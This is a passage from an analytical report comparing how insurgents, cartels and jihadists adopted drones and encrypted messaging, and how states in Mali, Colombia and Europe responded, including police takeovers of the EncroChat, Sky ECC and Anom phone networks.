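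The claim about air superiority also needs qualifying, because government and Russian aircraft still bomb most of the country. Like the Islamic State in Mosul, the rebels have become dangerous at low altitude, and they threaten aircraft that are on the ground or flying low. Dass lists two Malian helicopters that the FLA brought down in operations involving drones, in July 2024 and February 2025. Such losses matter because the army depends heavily on aircraft to reach its isolated bases.

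The rebels have kept up their attacks since April. In July they fought a long battle, with heavy losses, for the base at Anefis, in the Kidal region. ACLED's senior analyst for West Africa warned that losing the base would leave Aguelhok dependent on supplies flown in. In September, within 24 hours, JNIM attacked a post near Bamako and launched one-way attack drones at a drone base at Sévaré, in central Mali, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). The army had received new Turkish drones at Sévaré less than two months earlier.

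On 28 September JNIM used drones to open an ambush on a Malian and Russian convoy near the town of Niono, and local sources said at least four Russians died. On 4 December the FLA said it had launched five one-way attack drones at the base at Léré, in the Timbuktu region, a day after similar attacks there, according to Europa Press' *Un grupo rebelde tuareg reivindica nuevos ataques con drones contra el Ejército* (2026). The army had not commented, and there was no information on casualties.

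### Russia's answer

Africa Corps responded by bombing more and using new drones. Lewis (2026), in *Russia’s Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase*, reports that the Conflict Insights Group, an American research organisation, identified at least ten strikes since April in which Russian forces used the Lancet, a one-way attack drone, together with a surveillance drone. Russian forces have also used the Iranian-designed Shahed and Russian versions of it.

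Using ACLED's data, the group calculated that air and drone strikes in Mali rose from just under seven a week in the year before the offensive to nearly 16 a week after it, and recorded deaths from them rose from just under 25 a week to more than 60. Both periods averaged between three and four deaths per strike, so the toll rose because strikes became more frequent, not deadlier.

Lancet strikes can explain only a small part of the increase. At nearly 16 strikes a week, there would have been more than 400 between late April and mid-November, and the ten identified Lancet strikes would be about 2% of them. The number of Lancet strikes is probably higher, since outsiders can identify the weapon only from published footage or wreckage. Still, most of the increase probably came from aircraft and drones the two forces already had.

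If any use of one-way attack drones counts as a match, the adoption lag in Mali was about 21 months, from Tinzaouaten in July 2024 to the months after April 2026. Myanmar's army took about 16 months to overtake the resistance, but its soldiers flew their own drones. In Mali, Africa Corps runs the long-range campaign, according to Military Africa's *Africa Corps runs Mali’s long-range drone war with Russian systems* (2026). Mali would therefore lose this capability if the Russians left.

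Mali's own drones also depend on foreigners. In August 2024, Mali agreed to pay the Turkish manufacturer Baykar $210 million for six Akıncı drones, which are larger than the TB2. The head of the state security agency, which answers directly to Goïta, signed the contract, although the agency's annual budget was only about $30 million. The Sentry, which obtained the contract, found that Baykar could withdraw without liability if it failed to get an export licence for a single component, and that Mali would have to pay even after a war or a coup.

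The price works out at $35 million per drone, including whatever support the contract covers. The same sum would buy 70,000 small armed drones at $500 each. The two types do different jobs, so this does not mean Mali should have bought small drones instead. But the rebels can replace their losses at a price a smuggling network can afford, while the government needs large contracts and a foreign supplier's consent.

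### Closing the gap or raising the death toll

Malian and Russian forces have retaken some of the territory they lost in April, and the Russian strikes may have helped. *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* (Allen, 2025) found that Turkish drones had helped governments in the Sahel hold or recover ground. Nobody has separated the effect of the drones from that of ground troops in either case, and the fall of Kidal showed that such gains could be temporary.

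Large drones work best against forces that move in the open. Ethiopia used them to help turn back an offensive by Tigrayan forces, who had no drones and little air defence. Allen argues that large drones are much less effective against guerrillas who scatter and live among civilians, as JNIM's fighters do, and that they cannot hold or govern territory. In Iraq and Syria, air strikes on the Islamic State's drone workshops worked better once the group had few places left to rebuild, but JNIM and the FLA still have many.

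Before the Lancets arrived, Mali's army could already bomb its enemies from the air, but it lacked a reliable way to protect bases, convoys and parked aircraft from small drones. The jammers at Aguelhok did not stop the attack there. China restricted supplies to the rebels fighting Myanmar's army, but Mali has no country to do the same. In November Mali's foreign minister called the armed forces' ability to adapt to drone attacks "a critical issue". JNIM's attacks are running at about twice the 2025 rate, which suggests that extra bombing has not yet made up for this lack of protection.

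The rise in deaths is easier to establish, although not every victim was a civilian. *A Recurring Pattern* (Vandermeersch, 2026), a joint investigation by Bellingcat and Jeune Afrique, located more than a dozen Malian drone strikes, some of which reportedly killed civilians. In July 2025 state television presented one of them, in the town of Zouera, as a successful attack on a terrorist supply vehicle, but the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said it had killed four people, three of them girls. In October 2026 activists and separatists said a drone strike near the Mauritanian border had killed at least 13 civilians, while the army said it had targeted militants (ABC News, *Mali drone strike kills 13 civilians, activists say*, 2026).

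The Conflict Insights Group expects these deaths to help the jihadists recruit, but this will be hard to test while so many other things drive people to join. Milnes and Lyammouri found that JNIM had used drones after government air strikes, apparently in retaliation. In the shorter term, more bombing could also bring more drone attacks on the bases that still lack protection.

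## Colombia and Mexico: criminal money and slow public purchasing

Colombia's security forces have dominated the country's skies for decades, and the air force has flown surveillance drones since 2005. But armed groups now attack soldiers and police with cheap drones several times a week. In December 2025 the government announced a nationwide defence against drones, but a year later still had not bought one.

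The Central General Staff (EMC) and the National Liberation Army (ELN) carry out nearly all the attacks. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), once the country's largest guerrilla army, signed a peace agreement in 2016. The EMC, led by a commander known as Iván Mordisco, is the largest of the FARC factions that rejected it. The ELN is a separate guerrilla movement. According to *27.000 combatientes y récord en disputas* (Cajiao, Arias and Tobo, 2026), Colombia's armed groups had about 27,000 members at the start of 2026, 5,000 of them new. They fight the state and each other for the profits of cocaine and illegal mining.

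### Counting the attacks

Colombia's security forces registered 716 drone attacks between 2023 and 1 October 2026, according to an analysis by the Ideas for Peace Foundation (FIP), a Colombian think tank. Of these, 318 took place in 2026, about one every 20 hours. Radio Santa Fe's *En Colombia cada 20 horas se registra un ataque con drones* (2026) reprints the analysis but wrongly credits it to Indepaz, another institute.

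Colombia's Defence Ministry counted 333 "effective" drone attacks in 2025, meaning ones that hit a target or caused damage. The ministry's larger figure of 8,395 covers attempted attacks, according to *Colombia Drone Warfare* (Blanco Paz, 2026). *Drones* (El Deber, 2026), a Bolivian newspaper's reprint of a French radio report, describes all 8,395 as "attacks" and says they killed 20 people and wounded almost 300. The ministry says it jammed about 96% of attempts, which is consistent with the two figures, since 333 is about 4% of 8,395.

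The total works out at 23 attempts a day, but it depends on how the ministry defines an attempt. A soldier who jams an approaching drone often cannot tell whether it is carrying a bomb, watching the base or filming a farm, so some of the 8,062 failures may not have been attacks. The 96% failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the jammers protect troops.

| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
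|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED, attack events | 1 | 38 | 149 | – |
| Defence Ministry, effective attacks | 0 | 61 | 333 | – |
| Security forces' register, from FIP | 2 | 119 | 277 | 318 (to 1 October) |
| Defence Ministry, attempts | – | – | 8,395 | – |

The official register has more attacks than the ministry for 2024 and fewer for 2025, so the people compiling the figures must have used different rules. News reports usually quote the ministry's 445% increase between the two years. The register's increase is 133%, which is still steep.

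Most of the growth in 2026 came from the ELN, which carried out 36 attacks in all of 2025 and 132 in the first nine months of 2026. Everyone else carried out 241 attacks in 2025 and 186 in those nine months, about 20 a month in both periods. The EMC still has the largest total, with 512 of the 716 attacks.

President Abelardo de la Espriella, a conservative who took office on 7 August 2026, describes the surge in drone attacks as retaliation for his security crackdown, according to ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026). His explanation fits August, the worst month so far, with 56 attacks. It cannot explain the earlier rise under his predecessor, Gustavo Petro, when attacks climbed from 13 in January to 32 in May, according to a June update from the UN (2026). El Espectador's *Colombia podría registrar hasta 140 ataques con drones* (2026) reports a forecast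 of up to 140 attacks in the three months from December, compared with about 107 in three months at the average pace of 2026.

### Who gets hurt

The UN recorded 121 drone attacks in Colombia between January and May 2026, which killed 21 people and wounded 145. Colombia's ombudswoman, Iris Marín, published the same figures in September, according to B.T.'s *Guerillaer i Colombia mere end fordobler droneangreb i 2026* (2026). Civilians made up 32% of the victims, or about 53 people. Soldiers and police were the main targets, but 14 attacks hit homes and three hit schools.

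The security forces' register lists 487 people killed or wounded since 2024, only 61 of them civilians. The UN counted almost as many civilian victims in five months alone. In July 2025 a drone killed a child and injured 11 other civilians in Tibú, near the Venezuelan border, during a fight between two armed groups. An attack that October injured eight schoolchildren and four other civilians in the south-western department of Cauca, according to *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), a study by the UN's mine action service (UNMAS). In June 2026 another attack in Cauca seriously injured six children and an adult, according to Latin America Reports' *Colombia’s top military commander says army facing increasingly sophisticated drones*. These three incidents would account for about half of the register's civilian victims in almost three years, which makes its civilian figure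 look doubtful.

Soldiers and police report their own casualties reliably, but villagers under an armed group's control may be afraid to report anything. The register therefore probably records attacks on the security forces fairly well and civilian harm poorly. Neither count includes people who fled their homes or stopped sending children to school because they could not tell a surveillance drone from an armed one.

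### Money, supply and training

Armed groups in Colombia first used drones for business. In 2018, residents of Tumaco, on the Pacific coast, reported drones watching over illegal coca crops. Groups still use drones to find coca fields and mining areas and to help with extortion, so a drone can earn back some of its cost between attacks. Camilo Mendoza, a retired air force major, told ABC News that the groups have a bigger budget than the authorities. A local commander with cocaine money can probably spend more at short notice than an army battalion, but it is hard to believe that the groups have a bigger budget than the state as a whole.

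The sums involved are small. In early 2025 Mordisco boasted that his group could build a drone for 6 million pesos that would cost 36 million to buy. At the exchange rate of mid-November 2026, about 3,300 pesos to the dollar, those figures are roughly $1,800 and $10,900. He had reason to exaggerate, but even at the shop price, a hundred drones would cost about $1.1 million.

Groups at first imported drones legally from the United States, China and Russia. The war in Ukraine then expanded the world's supply, and they bought more through Venezuela. In 2025 Colombia's government restricted imports of drone parts to two entry points, Cartagena and Bogotá. In late November 2026 police in the southern city of Pasto seized three 3D printers that suspected EMC members had used to make drone parts and components for explosives. Mendoza thinks import controls made local production more attractive.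 One workshop is weak evidence of a national shift, but printers in city homes would be harder to find than jungle camps. China's export controls had a stronger effect on Myanmar's resistance because China was the resistance's main source of drones.

The armed groups had explosives expertise before they had drones. After the 2016 agreement, dissident factions recruited FARC veterans who had made bombs and landmines for years. Flying took longer to learn. The ELN and the dissidents used to send people to Venezuela for training but now run their own schools in Colombia. Colombia One's *Clandestine Drone Schools in Colombia*, citing military sources, says the ELN controls a network of them. FIP says some groups also send members to legal flying academies, and that training a drone pilot takes less time than training a fighter.

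The influence of the war in Ukraine is less certain. FIP reports that groups are believed to have hired instructors who returned from the war or to have sent people to train. Tiziano Breda, an ACLED analyst, said in the French radio report that some Colombian mercenaries had brought back knowledge of tactics and supply chains. Neither source identifies an individual or an attack that depended on such training. The groups also had plenty of chances to learn by practice by 2024, when the security forces recorded 119 attacks.

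### Three drones and a radar

In September 2026 or shortly before, three one-way attack drones crashed into an air traffic radar at Candelaria, in the western department of Valle del Cauca. FIP attributes the strike to the Jacobo Arenas Western Bloc, part of the EMC. The radar is part of a project worth more than 370 billion pesos, about $112 million, to extend the country's air coverage and make flying safer.

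Three drones would cost about $5,400 at Mordisco's price and about $33,000 at the shop price. Comparing either sum with the project's $112 million would be misleading, because the project includes much more than one radar and FIP does not say how badly the drones damaged it. A better comparison is with the cost of guarding the site. A radar has to stay where it is, and small drones can reach it from a few kilometres away, so its owner must pay for protection every day, while the EMC pays only when it attacks.

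Jammers would have helped only if the drones that hit the radar were radio-controlled, which FIP does not specify. Colombian groups have also begun using cable-controlled drones. Blanco Paz dates the first documented strike with one to February 2026, and the UN had counted three incidents by the end of May. In one, authorities found an armed drone near Bogotá's main airport and made it safe. Physical barriers work against both kinds, as the nets at Myanmar's Tada-U airbase showed, but a working radar is harder to net than a hangar.

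The Candelaria strike also shows that the problem extends beyond the army. Armed groups can choose targets among Colombia's many airports, police stations, power lines and fuel depots. In July 2026 a drone attack on an airport in Catatumbo, a region on the Venezuelan border, wounded three people. ACLED recorded drone attacks in 12 municipalities in 2024 and 41 in 2025, according to The Guardian.

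Colombia's armed groups mostly use drones to wound soldiers, intimidate residents and keep the state away from smuggling corridors, whereas Myanmar's resistance used them to capture bases and towns. FIP compares the Colombian groups' advantage to the one the security forces gained 25 years ago, when new aircraft let them move troops quickly and bomb guerrilla camps, but this overstates what the groups have achieved so far. UNMAS doubts that they are trying to defeat the army. Their more limited aims do not require winning battles, and a few attacks a week may be enough.

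### The shield that nobody bought

Colombian defence officials have discussed the need for anti-drone systems since 2021, three years before drone attacks became a regular part of the war. In July 2025 the government sent Congress a bill to register drones and their users and to make it a crime to arm a drone. The Senate was still considering it in October, although the ministries had asked for urgent treatment.

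One night in December 2025, ELN fighters attacked an army base at Aguachica, in northern Colombia, with drones and other explosives. They killed six soldiers and wounded at least 31, according to Colombia One. That month the Defence Ministry announced a National Anti-Drone Shield of fixed, vehicle-mounted and portable systems. Its first phase had an approved budget of $271 million, according to cUAS Hub, a website on counter-drone technology. The cost of the whole project was about 6.2 trillion pesos, though some sources give up to 6.7 trillion. Dollar figures range from $1.68 billion to $1.9 billion, and much of that gap comes from a change in the exchange rate.

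The ministry intended to buy directly from manufacturers, with embassies helping to keep the process transparent, according to El Cronista. By March 2026 it had invited 117 companies from 27 countries to bid. Officials travelled to 12 countries and evaluated 22 foreign companies, according to Semana's *MinDefensa, Jorge Mora, denunció que el gobierno Petro “bloqueó la compra* (2026). Petro left office on 7 August without a contract. A week later the new defence minister, retired general Jorge Mora, formally closed the process, saying it had produced no workable solution.

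The argument became public in November, after an ELN attack on an army compound in Santa Rosa, in the northern department of Bolívar, killed three soldiers and wounded more than 30. *Rifirrafe entre Gobiernos de Petro y De la Espriella* (Alvarado Ríos, 2026) reports that Petro accused the new government of failing to spend money he had set aside for anti-drone systems that year. De la Espriella called this a lie and said that Petro's officials had not even left the necessary studies. Pedro Sánchez, who had run the project as Petro's defence minister, replied that the studies were in his handover report, which had recommended continuing the project.

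A third version blames one of Petro's own officials. According to González (2026), in *La viceministra De Petro que frenó la compra del Escudo Antidrones*, the money was ready, but Angélica Verbel, an inexperienced deputy defence minister, stopped the purchase.

These accounts conflict less over money than they appear to. The previous government had a budget for the first phase, which supports Petro, but it covered only about a sixth of the project, so Mora could fairly call the whole project unfunded. Everyone agrees that nobody signed a contract. They disagree about whether the new government inherited usable preparatory work, which only the handover report could settle. Either way, closing the process in August meant restarting much of it during the worst month of attacks.

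In mid-November The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia’s Defences* (2026) reported that the anti-drone shield still had no contract. On 4 December De la Espriella said the purchase was going ahead despite tight public finances, according to El Espectador's *De la Espriella asegura que avanza compra del Escudo Antidrones* (2026). His government wants a system that can also attack, but has not published a design or a date. Radio Santa Fe's *Abelardo De La Espriella ordena a comandantes anticiparse a ataques con drones* (2026) reports that at the same ceremony he ordered commanders to anticipate drone attacks and warned that he would not accept negligence. Commanders can move patrols or improve intelligence, but they cannot deploy equipment the state has not bought.

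### What the troops have instead

In October 2025 Colombia's army created its first battalion for operating and countering drones, with radio jammers and nearly 250 specialists in four companies. Spread across the 41 municipalities that had drone attacks that year, that would be about six people each. Other units also have jammers, but these have drawbacks, such as cutting off nearby residents' phones. In July 2025 the defense ministry presented a Colombian-made attack drone, but there is little evidence that soldiers use it routinely.

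Smaller purchases have moved faster than the shield. In November 2026 the navy awarded a 5 billion peso (about $1.5 million) contract for anti-drone equipment, with delivery due before the end of the year, according to Semana's *Primicia* (2026). The contract is worth less than a thousandth of the shield's price. Blanco Paz suggests that soldiers in remote areas may also have improvised defences, such as metal screens, that officials in Bogotá do not know about. Soldiers in Ukraine fit similar screens to their vehicles.

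Whether Colombia fits the definition of an inversion depends largely on how reliable the ministry's 96% figure is. If jammers stopped that share of armed drones in 2025, the army could counter most of them, and the armed groups' lead is limited to places without jammers and to cable-controlled drones. If many of the jammed drones were harmless, the groups have held a wider lead for more than two years, already longer than the 16 months Myanmar's army needed to overtake its opponents. The growth in successful attacks makes a wide lead more likely, but it could also come from groups launching far more drones.

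The shield might not end that lead. Experts consulted for *El escudo antidrones que no llegó y una amenaza que sigue creciendo* (Gutiérrez Restrepo, 2026) thought it would not be enough. Breda told the French radio reporters that the groups were already getting ahead of it by turning to cable-controlled drones. In June 2026 General Hugo Alejandro López Barreto, Colombia's top military commander, also described wire-guided drones as a current threat. A state that takes a year to choose equipment risks buying defences designed for the drones in use a year earlier.

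Mendoza blames the purchasing rules, since armed groups can buy at once without contract oversight. Faster procurement would help, but there are good reasons for oversight, especially of a multi-billion-dollar purchase from foreign companies. Buying small batches, as the navy did, avoids some of the delay and commits less money to equipment that may soon be obsolete. However, it does not give the army the connected national system that the shield was meant to provide.

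FIP recommends targeting people as well as drones, with priority given to instructors and suppliers. The coalition against the Islamic State similarly killed drone specialists in 2017, but by then the group was also losing its cities. Colombia's armed groups still control territory where they can train replacements, and arresting a supplier does little if another can buy the same drone legally.

### Mexico's cartels

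Mexico's cartels, like Colombia's armed groups, live on drug money, but they are criminal businesses without a guerrilla past. UNMAS lists Mexico as one of six Latin American countries where criminal organisations have used drones with explosives since 2017. Haugstvedt's list of verified attacks includes only 22 in Mexico, probably in part because outsiders can rarely confirm attacks between rival cartels in remote areas.

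UNMAS also cites reports that members of Latin American criminal organisations, mainly Mexican and Colombian volunteers, joined Ukraine's International Legion to obtain drone training. In Mali, Ukrainians reportedly trained a rebel group that was fighting Russian forces, whereas a recruit who joins the legion for a cartel would be deceiving Ukraine. UNMAS gives no number of such recruits and does not link any of them to an attack in Mexico, so the reports are better evidence that cartels want the skills than that they have acquired them.

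Seldon's *New Research Compares How Terrorist Groups and Cartels Are Using Drones* summarises a 2026 study based on ACLED and GTTAC data and case studies. State-sponsored groups, particularly those backed by Iran, had advanced furthest and used military-grade drones in precision strikes and alongside other weapons. Terrorist groups without a state sponsor were more like the Mexican cartels. Both relied on commercial drones, scattered suppliers and improvised modifications, and used the drones mainly for surveillance and for dropping explosives over short distances.

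The study also found that terrorist drone attacks were deadlier overall, while cartels attacked civilians more often. The difference in deaths may reflect Iranian weapons more than the attackers' aims, since the terrorist category includes the Houthis and Hezbollah, which Iran arms. Comparing cartels only with unsponsored groups would show how much the aims matter. The finding about civilians is more reliable because GTTAC leaves out many attacks on soldiers in battle. That omission should make terrorist groups look more focused on civilians than they are, yet cartels still attacked civilians more often.

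Colombia's armed groups fit more than one of the study's categories. They raise money and buy drones much as cartels do, but three-fifths of the attacks the UN counted were on soldiers or police, a pattern closer to an insurgency's. Drug income, which researchers also test as a statistical predictor of drone adoption, gives the Colombian groups and the cartels steadier funding than the donations Myanmar's resistance depended on. It has not given either of them long-range drones like those Iran supplies to the Houthis.

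## Encrypted messaging: an early lead that police partly reversed

An armed group needs only phones to communicate in secret, whereas Colombia's groups had to buy drones, train pilots and open flying schools before drones were much use to them. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company carrying the message cannot read it, so it cannot give the text to the police even if a court orders it to. Once companies built this encryption into ordinary messaging apps, anyone with a smartphone could use it, usually for free and without knowing how it works.

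Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues describe armed groups adapting consumer products and improving along with them, but a messaging app needs almost no adapting. Encryption also changes what a state must do to catch up. Myanmar's army could match the resistance by buying the same drones, but police gain nothing against an armed group by encrypting their own messages. They must either read its members' messages or catch the members without reading them.

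### From special software to ordinary apps

Jihadists at first made their own tools. In 2007 the Global Islamic Media Front, a propaganda network that supported al-Qaeda, released Mujahideen Secrets, a program that encrypted messages. The drawback of such software was that hardly anyone but a sympathiser had a reason to install it. Anwar al-Awlaki, a Yemeni-American preacher who recruited for the movement, corresponded with radicalised Westerners by email. In at least one case he helped plan a possible attack, according to *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Meleagrou-Hitchens and Hughes, 2017).

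Using an ordinary messaging app did not in itself mark someone as a militant, because millions of people used the same apps for other reasons. Islamic State supporters used Telegram, Surespot, Kik and others, and the group published advice on which to choose. It distrusted products from Western companies and reportedly told followers to avoid WhatsApp (Pereira, 2021, *Shining Light on the “Going Dark” Phenomenon*). A few technically skilled members could choose an app for thousands of followers, who only had to install it.

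### Planning attacks by message

Encrypted apps helped the Islamic State organise attacks in countries its members could not easily reach. In the years after 2001, a typical al-Qaeda recruit had to meet an operative, travel to a training camp and return home. Jim Baker, a former FBI general counsel, told Pereira that each step gave the authorities a chance to notice him. By the mid-2010s, military pressure and tighter Turkish border controls had made it harder for the Islamic State to send fighters home. *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018), an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes remote planning as the group's response.

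A remote planner was an Islamic State member, usually in Syria or Iraq, who met sympathisers through social media, moved the conversation to an encrypted app and coached them towards an attack. HSToday, a security news site, limits the term to plots that involved sustained online contact but no physical connection, such as camp training. In The Irish Times article *Islamic State adds a layer of sophistication in Europe*, Gartenstein-Ross said the planner tried to replace an entire physical network without meeting the attacker. He thought the method depended on social media as much as on encryption, because a planner first had to find people to coach.

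The best-known English-speaking planners worked from Raqqa, in a group of about a dozen that the FBI called "the Legion". Its most prominent member, Junaid Hussain, was a British former hacker who suggested targets, encouraged people who were hesitating and asked for videos in which attackers pledged allegiance. Pereira's list of planners also includes Siful Sujan, who bought drone parts through his companies in Wales.

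The method did more damage in Europe. Los Angeles Times (2017) linked Rachid Kassim, a French former rapper, to nine plots in France in 2016, nearly all of which failed. Investigators had at first attributed at least two of them to attackers acting alone. An air strike killed Kassim in Mosul in February 2017. The evidence of planning is thinner for other attacks. Anis Amri, who drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016, had been in touch with Islamic State operatives through Telegram at least once, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. A single known contact could mean coaching or only a last message before the attack.

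The Islamic State continued to plan attacks remotely after it lost its territory. *Islamic State-Khorasan Province’s Virtual Planning* (Dass, 2024) describes how the group's Afghan branch still guides attackers through messaging platforms.

### What encryption contributed

American court records provide the most detailed evidence of how much difference the apps made. Meleagrou-Hitchens and Hughes found 38 plots and attacks in the United States inspired by the Islamic State between March 2014 and March 2017. At least eight involved contact with a remote planner, six of them in 2015. Pereira's later study covers 181 Islamic State supporters who were charged or died while attacking from 2015 to 2019. Nearly a quarter had used encrypted apps, and Pereira thinks the true share is higher because court documents do not always mention them. Remote planners were in touch with at least 13 of the 172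 people indicted and directed at least four of the 18 attacks.

The four directed attacks are weaker evidence than the total suggests. One is Justin Sullivan's murder of his elderly neighbour in North Carolina. Meleagrou-Hitchens and Hughes date it to December 2014 and say nobody has fully established the motive. In two others, Usaamah Rahim and Fareed Mumuni attacked officers who had come to question or arrest them, so neither carried out the attack he had been discussing.

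In May 2015, two gunmen opened fire at a contest for cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad in Garland, Texas, injuring an off-duty officer before another officer shot them dead. Shortly before the attack, one of them, Elton Simpson, had exchanged 109 encrypted messages with an overseas terrorist, and the FBI never learned their contents. American officials often cited the case as an example of "going dark", their term for losing access to communications that a court has allowed them to read. But Pereira also lists Simpson among those against whom the FBI had used undercover sources, so the FBI already had other ways of learning about him.

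In most cases the plotters gave themselves away or someone reported them. Undercover sources gathered information on at least six of the 13 people in touch with planners, and tips from relatives or others drew attention to at least two. Sullivan's father called the emergency services because his son was destroying Buddha statues. Another planner, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, unknowingly introduced an American supporter to an FBI informant, believing the man could help with an attack. Emanuel Lutchman, a New York supporter, recruited three accomplices who were all working for the FBI.

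Some suspects were inconsistent about security. Munther Omar Saleh, a student in New York, emailed himself instructions that Hussain had sent him through an encrypted app. Yet when an FBI informant contacted him online, he refused to talk freely until someone with authority in the Islamic State vouched for the informant.

Remote planning made some of these failures likely. Planners had to let strangers into their chats to recruit, and because they never met them, they could not easily tell supporters from informants. Encryption protects a message in transit, but it does not stop the recipient from giving it to police. Seized phones also contained evidence, and after Sullivan's arrest investigators recovered messages to Hussain that Sullivan had deleted.

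Court records mostly cover people the authorities caught, and Pereira left out Americans who succeeded in joining the Islamic State abroad. The records would also omit plots that were abandoned unnoticed. But attacks are hard to miss, so if encryption had let many directed plots go ahead, more than four of the 18 attacks should have shown signs of it, unless the attackers completely hid their contacts with a planner.

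Encryption did make investigations more labor-intensive. Watching one suspect around the clock can take 30 to 40 agents, technicians and analysts. The FBI could reportedly do this for only 50 to 100 of the 1,000 people it considered most likely to turn violent, and watching that many would take 1,500 to 4,000 staff.

Air strikes probably did more than any police method to reduce the number of directed plots after 2015. One killed Hussain in August 2015, and another killed al-Sudani in April 2016. The effect of the strikes is hard to isolate because Twitter began suspending Islamic State accounts on a large scale in the second half of 2015, which made it harder for the surviving planners to find recruits.

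### Phones sold to criminals

Many drug traffickers paid for special phones instead of using free apps. EncroChat, one of the best-known suppliers, charged about €1,000 for a phone and €1,500 for a six-month subscription, so a customer's first year cost about €4,000. The company offered support at any hour and could erase a phone remotely, according to *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) by Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors.

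French gendarmes began investigating EncroChat in 2017 because they kept finding its phones in operations against organised crime. The company used servers in France, and with a judge's authorisation the gendarmes installed software that gave them access to users' messages from 1 April 2020, according to Lannier (2026), *EncroChat – A Judicial Chronology*. French and Dutch investigators then shared the data with other countries. Counting from 2017, the police's adoption lag was about three years, roughly twice as long as Myanmar's army took to overtake the resistance in drone strikes.

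When EncroChat closed, many of its customers moved to a rival, Sky ECC, Dutch police said in Computer Weekly's *Police crack worlds largest cryptophone network*. By then, French police had been intercepting traffic on Sky ECC's servers for about a year, since June 2019, according to the Dutch report *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (Crimesite, 2026). Dutch specialists worked out how to decrypt the messages, and from February 2021 investigators could read them live. Police arrested large numbers of people on 9 March.

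The FBI went further and ran a service itself. In 2018 it had closed Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, which left about 20,000 users looking for alternatives, Courthouse News reported. The FBI's replacement, Anom, launched in October 2019 and spread by word of mouth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the FBI hoodwinked global crime networks* (2021). Anom had only 3,000 active users until police dismantled Sky ECC in March 2021, and about 9,000 by June, according to court documents cited by Corder, Perry and Spagat. The U.S. Department of Justice says more than 300 criminal syndicates bought Anom phones.

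| Service | Users | Messages collected | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat | 32,000 to 66,000, depending on the source | over 115 million | 6,558 by June 2023 |
| Sky ECC | about 170,000, of whom police monitored 70,000 | hundreds of millions | no total available |
| Anom | over 12,000 devices | over 27 million | at least 800 |

The Sky ECC figures come from Eurojust's *New major interventions to block encrypted communications of criminal networks* (2021). For EncroChat, Eurojust estimates over 60,000 users and Lannier gives over 66,000, while Partouche and Berthélémy (2024), a French lawyer and a digital rights campaigner, count 32,000 users whose messages police collected. If everyone arrested was a user, police had arrested between a tenth and a fifth of users within three years. Most users therefore stayed free, though many must have lost partners, money or shipments. Authorities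 seized or froze nearly €900 million.

Eurojust calls all 115 million items "criminal conversations", but no court has considered more than a fraction of them.

### A single point that police can take over

Each of these phone networks depended on a small company that ran the servers, managed the phones and sold mainly to people with something to hide. Police who gained control of the company's systems could read every customer's messages at once, in dozens of countries, without first identifying any of them. They may not have had to break any encryption to read EncroChat messages. France's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, found in 2023 that investigators had captured the data in readable form. Police did have to decrypt Sky ECC messages, but its central servers had let them collect the traffic long before they could read it.

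It was also easier for police to justify a takeover legally when so many of a service's customers were criminals. In January 2025 the Court of Cassation held that collecting data on every EncroChat user was not mass surveillance, because the operation was limited to that one service.

WhatsApp also runs on a company's servers, but the messages on them are encrypted and its users are overwhelmingly ordinary people. A secret takeover would threaten the privacy of people in nearly every country, and no judge could plausibly describe it as aimed at criminals. The company also has engineers looking for intrusions and a reputation to protect. It can close accounts, much as a company that hosts an AI model can cut off a user, but doing so does not reveal what the account's owner wrote.

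Makers of specialist services have tried to make them harder for police to penetrate. MATRIX, a later network, ran on more than 40 servers in several countries and admitted customers only by invitation, according to Eurojust. French and Dutch investigators still read its traffic for three months and collected more than 2.3 million messages. The smaller total could mean that criminals had already scattered to other services, but three months of traffic on a smaller network would also contain fewer messages.

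One goal of the Anom operation was to "shake the confidence in this entire industry", according to an FBI document quoted by Corder and colleagues. Police have reversed the lead that criminals gained from specialist networks, but if the operation also shook that confidence, it may have made later investigations harder. Traffickers who no longer trust special phones may turn to ordinary apps, which police cannot take over in the same way.

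### Whether the evidence will stand

Investigators collected everyone's messages on these networks before looking for suspects, and defendants have contested this in court ever since. French law lets police use classified methods, a rule the Constitutional Council upheld in April 2022. Defendants therefore see selected transcripts but cannot examine the raw files or learn exactly how police obtained the messages.

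Defendants outside France face a further obstacle. In April 2024 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that prosecutors in other member states did not need a judge's approval to request data that France already held. It also ruled that the receiving country could not impose its own standards on how France had gathered the data. National courts could still exclude evidence if a defendant had no fair chance to respond to it. That September the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from people prosecuted in Britain because they had not first sought remedies in France. Lannier doubts that French courts would have heard them, since they were not parties to any case there.

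The European Court of Justice is now considering that gap in a Sky ECC case brought by a man prosecuted in Germany. France, Sweden and the Czech Republic oppose giving such defendants a remedy in France, while Estonia and the European Commission support one, according to *SkyECC before the CJEU* (2026) by the Joint Defense Team, a group of defence lawyers, some of whom brought the case. In October 2026 a court in Catanzaro, in southern Italy, excluded all the Sky ECC chats from one prosecution because the defendants could not challenge the French operation in France or Italy. The same group describes the judgment in *SkyECC Evidence Excluded in Italy* (2026).

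Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the European Court of Justice, has since concluded that foreign defendants should in principle be able to challenge the interception before a French court. The European court often follows such opinions but has not yet ruled. According to Crimesite, Biondi did not find the interception unlawful or think courts must automatically exclude the evidence. His reasoning may not apply directly to many Dutch cases, because the Netherlands obtained much of its data through a joint investigation team, under partly different rules.

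Such a ruling would probably slow prosecutions more than undo them, unless French judges eventually found the operation illegal. Prosecutors are still opening cases based on the messages. In July 2026, Eurojust (2026) announced a new operation to coordinate Sky ECC investigations in the Western Balkans, more than five years after police shut the network down.

### Access to ordinary apps

Police cannot take over a mass-market service, so some governments want its owner to keep a way to read customers' data when a court orders it. Officials call this lawful access, and critics call it a backdoor.

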